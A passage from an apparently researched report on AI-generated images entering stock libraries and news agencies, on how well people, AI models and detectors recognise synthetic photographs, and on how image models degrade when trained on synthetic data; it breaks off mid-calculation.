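Shutterstock does not let contributors upload AI images. Shutterstock's *Why was my content rejected as non-licensable content* explains that generators draw on the work of many artists, so no individual can own the output. But Shutterstock adds the images that customers make with its own generator to its collection, where other customers can license them. The rule therefore mainly excludes images from other companies' generators, rather than synthetic images in general, and its stated reason is copyright, not whether a picture shows something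 that happened.

Getty Images bans AI images from its library. Its subsidiary iStock also bans them from its creative library, according to iStock's *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries*. The iStock piece is a sales pitch to customers of Adobe and Shutterstock, and most of its warnings are about copyright. Getty seems to enforce its ban with some care. An illustrator wrote on Adobe's forum that Getty wanted to see the working steps behind every vector drawing. But The Forward found that iStock was still removing fake pictures of the war in Israel and Gaza after they had gone on sale.

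### The "Exclude Generative AI" filter

Adobe Stock has a filter called "Exclude Generative AI" that hides images marked as AI-generated. It depends on contributors marking their images or on moderators noticing when they haven't. An unmarked AI image stays in the results, and customers who have used the filter have an extra reason to think it is real.

In January 2025 Adobe Stock briefly filtered out AI images by default. In a forum thread, *ATTENTION! Starting today, Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers BY DEFAULT!* (2025), contributors of AI images complained that this would ruin their sales. One forum volunteer who also buys pictures was pleased, because he had previously needed several clicks to find the filter and had to set it again on every visit. Adobe restored the old setting within three days, and an employee later described the change as a test on some customers.

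Several customers say the filter lets AI images through. Al Yonder was making an environmental documentary series that could not use any AI material. He downloaded ten video previews and had begun placing clips in the film when he found that at least three of the ten were AI-generated (*Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use*, 2025). In the same month, the German forum post *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025) reported countless AI images in a search limited to photos with AI excluded. Two months later, *Created using generative AI tools* (2025) asked how top-rated contributors got obvious AI images approved without the tag.

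Other libraries can receive the same files. In *User with Adobe AI generated footage is cross selling to Shutterstock*, jackthegiantkiller (2026) complained that a client had sent stock footage from Shutterstock made with Adobe's AI. The contributor was allegedly selling it on both sites, although Shutterstock's rules forbid it.

Three clips out of ten does not establish an error rate of 30%, because complaints, like the screenshots of Google's results, are not a random sample. Customers can also mistake a real picture for an AI one. The forum volunteer who answered Al Yonder said that Adobe's own moderators sometimes make this mistake and reject genuine work.

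Adobe has confirmed that its collection contained much material that broke its rules. In September 2024, it reported that it had tripled its moderation team and had reclassified or removed over 100,000 items after an audit (Adobe 2024). It did not say how many of these were unlabelled AI images. A researcher could estimate the error rate by randomly sampling a few hundred unmarked photographs and asking the contributors for the original camera files, but no one seems to have tried.

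### Pictures of the Israel-Hamas war

In November 2023 the Australian news site Crikey reported that several websites had used an AI image of an explosion in Gaza without saying that it was fake. The image came from Adobe Stock. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict* found that most of the results for "Israel-Palestine conflict" were AI images, including one of a mother and child in the rubble. Adobe replied that the pictures had been labeled as AI both when contributors submitted them and when they went on sale.

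The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They’re AI fakes* (2023) reported that a search for "Gaza" returned about 13,000 results, of which more than 3,000 were labelled as AI images. Several of the top results appeared to be AI images with no label, including a series showing frightened children fleeing a ruined neighbourhood. A search for "Ukraine war" returned over 15,000 fake images.

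Adobe changed its policy later that month. In *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines*, Hayward (2023) told contributors that Adobe would no longer accept AI images with titles implying a real newsworthy event. In an announcement quoted in Light Stalking's *Adobe Stock Clarifies AI-Generated Historical Photos Policy*, Adobe added that stock pictures were "not real-world journalistic content". Adobe also said that publishers who use them in editorial work must mark them clearly.

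The new rule about titles does not restrict the pictures themselves. A contributor can rename "Explosion in Gaza" as "Smoke over a ruined city" and keep selling it. A publisher who licenses it can still caption it "Gaza", although a careless publisher can no longer blame the title for the mistake.

*So Far, A.I.-Generated Images of Current Events Seem Rare in News Stories*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, examined whether newsrooms were being fooled by these images. It searched Adobe Stock for AI images of wars and disasters, sorted them by number of downloads, and used Google's reverse image search to see where the most popular ones had appeared. It found no cases at high-profile publishers and few at legitimate news organisations. The publisher of Now Habersham, a small news site in Georgia, had "overlooked the notation" that a picture was AI-generated, and then replaced the picture. The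 Sheffield Telegraph and the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science had used AI images to illustrate real weather disasters. Many fake local news sites had used AI images too.

This is useful evidence against the more alarming reports of the time, several of which relied on a screenshot of a single picture. But the survey took only a few nights, and its author called it light. Like the Wikipedia volunteers' survey of December 2023, it covered only labelled images, and a reverse image search cannot find pictures used in printed textbooks or documentaries.

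### The Ansel Adams estate

Ansel Adams, who died in 1984, is known for his black-and-white photographs of the American West. In 2024 his estate found an AI image of snowy mountains above a lake on sale at Adobe Stock for $79.99, titled "Nature's Symphony: Ansel Adams-Style Landscape Photography—A.I. Generated". The estate posted a screenshot and told Adobe, "You are officially on our last nerve", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Ansel Adams Estate Condemns Adobe for Selling A.I.-Generated Images*.

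Adobe removed the image by the next day and blocked the contributor. Its rules already banned prompts that named other artists, and a search for "Ansel Adams" in the titles of AI-generated images would have found this one. The estate said it had been complaining privately since August 2023 and objected to having to police the site.

Buyers could see from the title that the picture was AI-generated, so the dispute was mainly about Adams's name. The name could still cause confusion later. A year earlier, Edward Hopper's name in a prompt had apparently caused confusion in Google's results.

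That September Adobe announced software to detect artists' names, which it called "often imperfect", and a button for reporting problems. The button was more useful to artists than to customers looking for real photographs. In February 2026 someone replying to Al Yonder complained that the button let users report only problems with people's names or intellectual property, not a missing AI label.

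### The SalamPix withdrawals

News agencies handle too many pictures to check each one. The Dutch agency ANP processes around 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur's *A question of trust*. Agencies therefore vet a supplier once and then trust what it sends. German courts have developed a principle called agency privilege, which generally protects publishers who rely on a recognised agency unless they have a concrete reason for doubt.

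This arrangement failed during the war between Iran and the US-Israeli coalition in early 2026. The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca passed them to the databases of dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany, and Der Spiegel and other publications took them from there. After the Belgian agency Belga raised doubts, ANP checked the files, found several signs that the images were not authentic, and blocked about 1,000 pictures.

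Der Spiegel asked the forensics company Neuramancer to examine five of the images. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that three were probably AI-generated, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the image generator Flux 2. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from.

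Other agencies blocked SalamPix or sent out "kill notices", which tell customers to stop using a picture. DW found that it had used SalamPix images too, removed them all and published corrections. Its fact-checkers also examined older SalamPix material. One picture, supposedly of a protest in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022, had deformed hands, a distorted face and windows that did not line up.

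The Mahabad picture matters most for the historical record. If DW is right, a synthetic image of a real protest movement went unnoticed for over three years. A researcher could have found it with a date, a place and an agency's name attached, which is much better provenance than a stock picture has. Paul Melcher, who wrote Kaptur's article, argues that the system worked because agencies traced the fakes and withdrew them. That is fair for the war pictures, which they caught within weeks, but less convincing for the Mahabad picture, which dates from 2022.

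Withdrawing everything from a supplier can also remove genuine pictures. The fifth picture that Neuramancer examined, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of manipulation. Some of the thousand pictures that ANP blocked were probably genuine too, and they came from a country where foreign agencies had few photographers. In 2006, Reuters similarly withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj after he had darkened the smoke over Beirut in one of them.

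Fakes also reach publishers by other routes. In Bauernschmitt's survey, 23.6% of picture buyers said in early 2026 that their publication had at some point published an AI image by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier. This is weak evidence of an increase, although he treats it as a clear one. With about 225 answers each year, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The figure also covers all past mistakes, so it would tend to rise even if mistakes were no more frequent than before. The survey did not record where the images came from.

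Bauernschmitt's figures for agencies need similar caution. Only 12 of the 21 agencies that took part revealed the size of their holdings, and two of those offered AI images. Agencies with many AI images may have preferred not to answer, and a picture agency, dpa Picture Alliance, funded the survey. Still, the gap between 0.015% and Adobe's 48% is far too large for these problems to explain.

### Historic picture libraries

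There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone selling a synthetic image through a stock library or picture agency as a genuine vintage photograph. The closest examples are the AI images of the Second World War and the attacks of 11 September 2001 that Pixel Envy found on Adobe Stock in 2023. Small businesses had used the September 11 pictures in commemorative posts, and a newsletter from the US Department of Veterans Affairs included an AI image of veterans.

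Pixel Envy suggested that a synthetic picture of a catastrophe might sometimes be kinder than a real photograph, since the people in the photograph may not want it to circulate. This argument is reasonable for pictures that are obviously illustrations, but much weaker for those that look like news photographs.

Textbook publishers and documentary makers who need genuine old photographs can go to a specialist such as TopFoto, a British library with negatives and prints dating from 1900. TopFoto's *Generative AI Policy* (2023) bans AI images made to look like photographs of real events. The library scans its own negatives and prints, so it can compare a suspicious file with the physical original. If it colours a photograph, it says so and keeps the uncoloured version available.

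TopFoto also takes pictures from other agencies and institutions, and asks these suppliers to confirm that they are not sending AI images. The German news agency dpa also generally prohibits AI-generated photographs in news. Neither policy can stop AI images from a supplier that lies about them or whose own sources have lied to it.

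## Whether people and machines take synthetic images for real sources

Anyone who cannot rely on a supplier's word has to judge the image itself, and experiments suggest that most people do this badly. Their answers were about as accurate as guessing when the fakes were hand-picked or came from the best recent generators. In one recent test, AI models and detection software missed even more of the fakes than people did, although they almost never mistook a real photograph for a fake.

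Someone who sees a synthetic picture of a 1910 market can fail to notice that it is synthetic, believe that markets looked like that, or cite it as evidence in a book. These don't always happen together. A viewer who knows the picture is fake can still take a false idea from it, and an author who thinks it is real may leave it out because its origin is unknown. Most experiments test only whether people notice a fake. A few measure belief or memory, and none seems to have measured citation.

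### People and synthetic photographs

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran an online game in which players sorted 20 pictures into real and AI-generated. The pictures came from a set of 120 showing men and women in everyday settings. Pavão made the synthetic ones by feeding the captions of real photographs into Midjourney and keeping the most realistic results. In 233 games, 165 players averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 56% of the real pictures and 52% of the synthetic ones. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

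Pavão made the test hard on purpose, so these figures do not describe the average AI picture. But people who post synthetic pictures also tend to choose their best attempts. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues examined the effect of such selection in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), a much larger experiment with 50,444 participants and almost 750,000 judgements. They made more than 3,000 pictures with three generators, kept 450 that did not look synthetic at first glance, and mixed them with 149 genuine photographs. Human selection affected how realistic the pictures seemed, which suggests that mass-produced fakes that nobody had selected would be easier to recognise.

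Accuracy in this experiment also depended on the kinds of mistakes in the picture and how complex the scene was, from a close-up portrait to an unposed group. A synthetic portrait of an ancestor and a synthetic picture of a street market may therefore not be equally convincing.

The largest recent test of newer generators used photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had a chatbot describe 200 genuine photographs and gave each description to six generators, without selecting the best results. Then 136 people with no forensic training each judged ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures. They were right 65% of the time overall, but they caught 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen Image Plus and only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Pavão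 got results this close to chance only by selecting the best fakes.

The experiments' results seem to conflict on whether looking longer helps. Pavão's players did better on pictures they studied for longer, but in Tan and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest. People chose their own viewing time in both tests, so a slow answer may just mean the picture was difficult. Kamali and colleagues varied the viewing time at random, so their finding that it affects accuracy is better evidence.

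None of these experiments used old photographs or had historians as participants, and apparently no published study has tested how well historians can tell synthetic archival-style images from genuine photographs. Historians should do better than other people when a picture contains a historical mistake, such as the wrong helmet at Gallipoli, but may have little advantage otherwise. Old photographs could also be harder to judge than new ones, because grain and fading hide the small details in which generators make mistakes.

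### Genuine works taken for fakes

Participants in Tan and colleagues' test also called 36% of the genuine photographs synthetic. They did worst on receipts, rejecting 51% of the real ones. Many of their reasons concerned ordinary wear. One person objected that a receipt was "warped, not a clean rectangle", and another that the creased parts did not join up naturally. Old prints are often creased and warped too, so people could easily reject them for the same reasons.

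This kind of mistake matters most where fakes are rare. Suppose ten of an archive's 1,000 photographs are synthetic. A viewer with the error rates from this experiment would catch six or seven of the fakes but also reject about 354 of the 990 genuine photographs, so fewer than one in fifty of the rejected pictures would be fake. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers warned participants that some pictures might be synthetic. People who expect few fakes would reject fewer genuine pictures and miss more fakes.

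A false label can make people reject a genuine work too. In May 2026 an anonymous artist called SHL0MS posted on X part of a real *Water Lilies* by Claude Monet, which dates from about 1915 and hangs in a museum in Munich. He added the site's "Made with AI" label, claimed to have generated the picture, and asked people to explain why it was worse than a real Monet. Many people did. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* that one person wrote more than 700 words on its faults and another called it "cluttered slop".

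Some people with relevant training were not fooled. The painter Kendric Tonn called the painting "a very credible Monet", and the art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised the brushwork of a late Monet. The episode is weak evidence about how often people make this mistake, since SHL0MS asked only for criticism and nobody saw the painting without the label for comparison. But it shows that some people will readily find faults in a genuine work when told it is AI-generated.

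Expertise did not prevent such errors in a small test that used text instead of images. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two English scholars 20 paragraphs, half of them genuine Victorian prose and half generated by the researchers' TimeCapsule model. In nine of their 20 combined judgements of genuine passages (45%), the scholars said that a machine had written the passage. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s. The other dismissed a passage by Anthony Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence".

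The scholar who rejected Trollope caught all ten generated passages, while the other accepted four as genuine, one of them because it was "boring as hell". Two people and 20 passages are far too few to give a reliable error rate. The scholar who caught every fake also rejected at least four of the ten genuine passages, so his success may have come partly from a general suspicion.

### Beliefs and memories

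Research on how fake pictures change people's ideas about the past long predates image generators. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italian participants either genuine or altered photographs of two protests. Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories* reports that there were 299 participants, aged 19 to 84. The altered picture of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest showed a crowd watching from the side as one man faced the tanks. The altered picture of a peaceful 2003 protest in Rome included riot police and a masked protester.

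People who saw the false Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many people had taken part. Those who saw the false Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and said they would be less inclined to join future protests. The pictures affected both younger and older adults.

A doctored photograph can change people's beliefs about a public event even when it is labelled as fake. Nash, in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, showed 203 British adults a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Some saw a version in which an artist had added protesters and riot police, either with or without the notice "This image has been Photoshopped". Both fakes raised people's estimates of the share of protesters among the spectators, and the notice made no reliable difference. In a separate check, 27 of 32 people could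 give the gist of the notice, so probably few people had missed it.

Nash then ran two experiments with photographs of the 2011 royal wedding, comparing a good fake with a deliberately bad one in which a police motorcycle had no front wheel. Even the bad fake raised people's estimates of how many protesters had been there. Across the three experiments, the fakes had a medium-sized effect on these estimates but no clear effect on answers to most of the other questions. Nash suggests that simply seeing protesters can make the idea of a protest feel familiar, or remind people of protests they have seen elsewhere.

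These results weaken the case for openly declared re-creations, because viewers may know from a label that a picture is fake and still absorb what it shows, such as the beaked mask in "Chloe vs History". However, Nash's participants answered within moments of seeing the photographs, so his experiments do not show how long the false beliefs last.

Recent experiments have used AI to make the changes. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs. After an unrelated task, they showed one group the same photographs again and another group versions edited with AI, for example to add soldiers or remove signs of climate change. The group that saw the edited versions reported significantly more false memories of the originals than the group that saw the unedited photographs. The effect was strongest in a group that saw AI videos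 made from the edited versions. This group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the unedited group and was more confident in them.

The participants were remembering photographs from earlier in the session, not events in their own lives. The result is therefore most relevant to people who know an original photograph and later see an altered version, such as a relative who sees an animated family portrait. It is less relevant to images of scenes nobody remembers, such as a market in 1910. Those images can still affect what people believe, and realism seems to matter for belief. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), a preregistered study, found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI image looked realistic and seemed to offer strong evidence.

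*Remembering the Unreal* (Atzeni, Santirocchi and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, with 198 participants in total, in which people could not tell AI faces from real ones but remembered the AI faces less well. A family could therefore mistake an invented portrait of an ancestor for a real photograph, yet remember it less well than they would a real one.

### From belief to citation

The evidence on whether people cite synthetic images as real sources comes from individual cases, such as the German publications that used the SalamPix pictures. Some people also submit fakes deliberately. Tan and colleagues mention customers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, and a California court that rejected an AI-generated video supposedly showing a real witness.

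The experiments on spotting fakes are weak evidence of what a careful historian would cite, because participants saw only a picture and could not check its provenance. The results apply better to a blogger who copies a picture from a search page, since the blogger has little more information than the participants had.

### General-purpose AI models

People who doubt a picture can also ask a chatbot about it. Tan and colleagues gave all 1,400 of their pictures to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, two versions of Gemini 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. They also tried three detectors, programs that estimate from the pixels whether an image is synthetic. The table shows the share of synthetic pictures that each AI model detected, and the last column gives the share for the most successful detector.

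| Source of the pictures | People | AI models, average | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen Image Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| All synthetic pictures | 65.4% | 44.1% | 9.2% |

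The four models never labeled a genuine photograph synthetic, so every picture they labeled synthetic was synthetic. The label "real" was much less reliable. If a model were shown 100 genuine photographs and 100 pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, at the average rates it would label as real all the genuine photographs and 94 of the fakes, so only 52% of the pictures it labeled real would be genuine. The models' stated confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7.

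Asking several models is not much better than asking one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 39% of the synthetic pictures, about four times the share expected if their errors had been independent. People and models shared fewer errors, so combining their judgments should help, but the majority of each was wrong about the same 15% of the pictures. Newer models may do better, though they will also have to judge images from newer generators.

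An AI model could also look for historical mistakes instead of traces in the pixels. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this, and is the one published experiment that seems to have used old photographs. The researchers collected photographs from eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929, and used an image generator to insert an object that came into use after 1930, such as a drone or a traffic cone. After people checked the results, 1,600 pairs of original and altered photographs remained.

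For each picture, Park and colleagues asked a model whether it contained the object and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. They then calculated how often a model drew the right conclusion from an object it had recognised:

score = altered scenes judged inconsistent ÷ altered scenes in which the model recognised the object

Two versions of Gemini 2.5 scored 91% and 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% and GPT-4o scored 74%. Most of the openly available models scored below 50%. One of them recognised a drone in a French scene from 1870–1919 and still labelled the scene consistent with the period. Some objects were much harder than others. On average, the 18 models correctly identified whether a traffic cone was present 93% of the time, but rejected only 20% of the scenes in which they had recognised one.

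The models might have been reacting to signs of editing instead of the object's date. To test this, the researchers also inserted objects that fitted the period. The four commercial models accepted between 84% and almost 100% of these scenes, so they were not just rejecting edited pictures. The researchers had used Gemini to choose and insert most of the objects, which could have favoured Gemini models. But Gemini still came first when a different company's generator inserted the objects.

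Three people took the same test with a smaller set of pictures and scored 89%. On the full question, which required them to accept the original and reject the altered version, their scores ranged from 68% for the Netherlands to 98% for China. The researchers do not describe the three as historians. Even a perfect score would not show that someone could authenticate a photograph, because a carefully made synthetic image in an archival style contains no anachronisms.

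For period art, the question is often who painted the picture. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had three generators imitate each of 39,530 paintings by 128 artists. They then asked six AI models whether each picture, original or imitation, was a real painting by a particular artist. They named either the right artist (or the one being imitated) or another at random.

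Some models mostly accepted whatever artist's name they were given. Mistral's Pixtral usually credited real paintings to the suggested artist even when the name was wrong, and did the same with many of the imitations made by Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rejected over 95% of those imitations, but it also left most of the genuine paintings unattributed, so its high rejection rate is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. The models rejected most of the imitations from the other two generators.

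None of the six models recognised the *Mona Lisa* as genuine, according to the study, although Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Can AI Recognize Art?* (2026) says only that they did not recognise it consistently. The wording of the question may have contributed to these results, because it suggested a name and allowed only a yes or no answer. An open question would have been closer to how most people ask. Still, Fu and colleagues warn that if a website used such a model to caption thousands of paintings automatically, the model's mistakes would become catalogue entries that other people could cite.

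### Detectors on scanned, grainy and compressed pictures

In the test by Tan and colleagues, the three detectors did even worse than the general-purpose models. One caught none of the 1,200 synthetic pictures, and another caught 1%. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the genuine photographs. The detectors date from 2020 to 2023, before the generators in the test. The results show that an old detector can fail almost completely on new generators, but they do not show how well current commercial detectors work.

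Many detectors depend on faint patterns in the pixels. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, describe one method, called DIRE, that adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it again. The program then compares each pixel with the original:

difference = |original brightness − reconstructed brightness|

A diffusion model usually reconstructs synthetic pictures more accurately than genuine ones. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 100 might come back as 98 in a synthetic picture and 90 in a photograph. A second program learns to recognise the differences between original and reconstruction that are typical of synthetic pictures. A watermark reader instead looks for a signal that someone deliberately placed in the picture.

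Cropping and compression, both routine on social media, can disturb these patterns. Kamali and colleagues cite a comparison in which such changes left four detection methods little better than guessing. In another study they cite, accuracy fell only from 90% to 85%, so the damage seems to depend on the detector. Some developers also train their software on blurred and compressed pictures to make it more robust, and Mahara and Rishe report that the detector DIRE continued to work on such pictures.

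No one seems to have published a test of detectors on scans of grainy old prints, so their accuracy on such scans is unknown. They could miss an archival-style synthetic image that someone had printed on old paper and scanned, because this would add real grain and paper texture that might hide the generator's traces. A detector trained on modern digital photographs might also mistake damage on a genuine print for signs of AI. An archive could check for these false positives fairly easily by running a detector on scans of prints it had catalogued before image generators existed.

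## Whether image models get worse when trained on synthetic images

Because software often fails to detect synthetic images, developers who collect images from the web will train on some of them. In experiments, image models get worse when each one is trained only on images generated by the previous one. They can keep improving if every round adds enough new real images, but often less than they would if trained on the real images alone. They may also stop generating rare subjects while their overall scores look good.

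Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, mostly because they define collapse differently and make different assumptions about what developers do with old data. *Model Collapse* (2026), an essay on art made with image generators, describes it as "observed chiefly in experimental settings", and no one seems to have shown that training on synthetic images made a commercial image model worse.

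### A worked example

Suppose a simple generator learns only how bright old photographs are. It fits a bell curve to the brightness of 100 real photographs. The curve is defined by two numbers, the average and the variance, which measures how widely the values spread. The generator then draws 100 new brightness values from its curve. The next generator fits its own curve to only those 100 values, draws 100 more, and so on.

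Each fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow, because the average of a sample lies closer to the sampled values than the true average does. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of this error. With n samples, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the true value, so with 100 samples every round multiplies it by 0.99:

expected variance after 100 rounds = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original

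The first generator could produce prints ranging from nearly black to nearly white. After 100 rounds, the prints usually vary much less in brightness, and their average brightness has probably drifted too.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. The expected variance stays constant, but only because a few runs end up with very large values. In a typical run, the variance would still fall to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds.

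Rare subjects can disappear much sooner. Suppose 1% of old photographs show a particular village. A random sample of 100 photographs again has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. If the next generator can produce only the kinds of scene in its training data, the village cannot return without new real photographs. The chance that the village has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if such a loop runs long enough, only one kind of scene remains.

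Real training sets are much larger, so they lose variance much more slowly. With a million samples, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of it. But a village that appears in just one of the million pictures is as likely to disappear in the first round as the village in the small example, because the expected number of pictures is one in both cases. With three expected pictures, the chance of disappearing is about 5%.

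### Experiments in which models got worse

Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, simulated a single round of contamination. They used Stable Diffusion to imitate ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by generating 1,400 pictures per category from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". They then replaced 20%, 40% or 80% of the real photographs with these pictures and trained new models on the mixtures.

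A standard object-recognition program was right 75.7% of the time when trained on real photographs, 72.6% when 40% of the training pictures were synthetic, 65.3% when 80% were, and 15.7% when all were. Part of the reason was that Stable Diffusion's pictures sometimes didn't match the intended meaning of the category name. For example, a titi is a monkey, but the word is also a name for people, plants and places, so the generated pictures showed a mixture of things.

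Hataya and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model to generate new pictures, and measured the results in three ways. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole collection of generated pictures with the whole collection of real ones, and lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones. Recall is the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover, so low recall means the model has lost variety.

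| Training images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 14.9 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| 20% synthetic | 12.6 | 0.699 | 0.621 |
| 40% synthetic | 11.0 | 0.730 | 0.585 |
| 80% synthetic | 12.5 | 0.795 | 0.490 |
| All synthetic | 16.9 | 0.831 | 0.364 |
| All real, but a fifth as many | 16.5 | 0.639 | 0.646 |

The model trained on 40% synthetic pictures had the best FID, although its pictures were already less varied. The model in the last row, trained on only a fifth of the real photographs, kept its variety, while a model trained on the same number of real photographs plus synthetic ones did not, so the synthetic pictures caused the loss, rather than a shortage of real ones. Stable Diffusion's pictures of each category were much less varied than the photographs, and more elaborate prompts helped only a little.

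The best-known experiments on repeated training with images come from Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", a name based on mad cow disease, which spread when cattle ate the remains of other cattle. The researchers trained an image generator on 70,000 photographs of faces and a small diffusion model on handwritten digits, then trained each later model only on pictures from an earlier one. Quality and variety fell within five rounds. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger each round, and by the tenth round the digits were illegible.

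They also tried a setting that makes a generator produce mostly its most typical pictures, which many commercial tools use to improve quality. The pictures stayed realistic but lost variety even faster. In the brightness example, suppose each generator draws values with only 90% of the variance of its fitted curve. After ten rounds, the variance is about a third of its original value, compared with about 90% without this setting. People who post only their best-looking attempts could have a similar effect on the web.

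Shumailov and colleagues reported similar damage in text models. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on the continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on continuations produced a sentence about St Peter's Basilica "in Rome or St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires". When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. However, those models also trained for twice as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the 10%.

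A more recent study suggests that varied pictures degrade more than simple ones. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, repeatedly trained diffusion models on their own output. Handwritten digits became repetitive but mostly remained recognisable. When they started with a small set of ImageNet photographs, most objects became unrecognisable within five rounds, and the pictures turned into simple textures or blobs of colour. Old photographs are much more like ImageNet than like digits, so images generated from them would probably degrade in the same way.

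These experiments are good evidence that a closed loop damages image models. They are weaker evidence about commercial models, whose developers have no reason to discard all their real photographs and train only on the previous model's output.

### Keeping old pictures and adding new ones

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied training each new model on the original real data plus everything generated since. According to Turgeman and Tirer's summary, the models still get worse, but only up to a limit. Dey and Donoho, in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), call the fact that this approach is enough to avoid collapse a "pleasant surprise".

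The brightness example shows where the limit comes from. The first generator's average is slightly wrong because it comes from only 100 photographs. If later generators discard the old data, every round adds a new error of similar size, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is about 63 times the original one. If they keep the old data, the second batch makes up only half of the collection, the third a third, and so on, so each new error matters less:

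expected squared error ≈ first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), the number in Dey and Donoho's title, however many terms it has. Keeping old data therefore limits the damage to an increase of about 64% in this example.

This seems to conflict with another of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments. They kept all the real faces in every training set, added a growing pool of synthetic ones, and found that the models still got worse, though more slowly. They concluded that a fixed set of real pictures only delays the decline. But if an experiment stops after a few rounds, an error that would level off looks much like one that would keep rising. So their result is weaker evidence about the long run than about the first few rounds.

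Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that repeated training on a mixture of real and synthetic data can remain stable if the first model is already good and the share of real data is high enough. Schaeffer and colleagues caution in *Position* (2025) that proving a certain share of real data is sufficient does not show that models will collapse with less.

Even a small supply of new real pictures makes a large difference. Suppose each round of the brightness example uses 10 new real photographs and 90 values from the previous generator. If v is the variance as a fraction of the original, and we ignore the drift of the average, then:

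next v = 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9v)

The variance settles at about 0.91, where both sides are equal, instead of falling to 0.37 after 100 rounds and continuing towards zero. Including the drift would raise the 0.91 slightly.

Ten new photographs have only about a 10% chance of including the village, so once it drops out of the training set, it takes about ten rounds on average to return. In the long run it would be missing from roughly two-thirds of the training sets, compared with 37% if every picture were real and new, and this loss would not show up in the variance.

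New real data can also repair a damaged model. Alemohammad and colleagues found that when new real data arrived in every round, the eventual quality depended on how much real and synthetic data each round used and how strongly the generator favoured typical pictures, not on how good the first model was. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, which is true when the loop is closed to new real data.

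Turgeman and Tirer's paper, published in November 2026, covers a more realistic case, in which developers keep all their data and add a new batch each round, but cannot tell which pictures in the batch are real. According to the paper, the fitted bell curve approaches the true one if and only if a certain total grows without limit. Each round adds to this total the share of real pictures in the new batch, multiplied by the batch's share of the whole collection.

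If all batches are the same size and 10% of each is real, the total is:

0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …)

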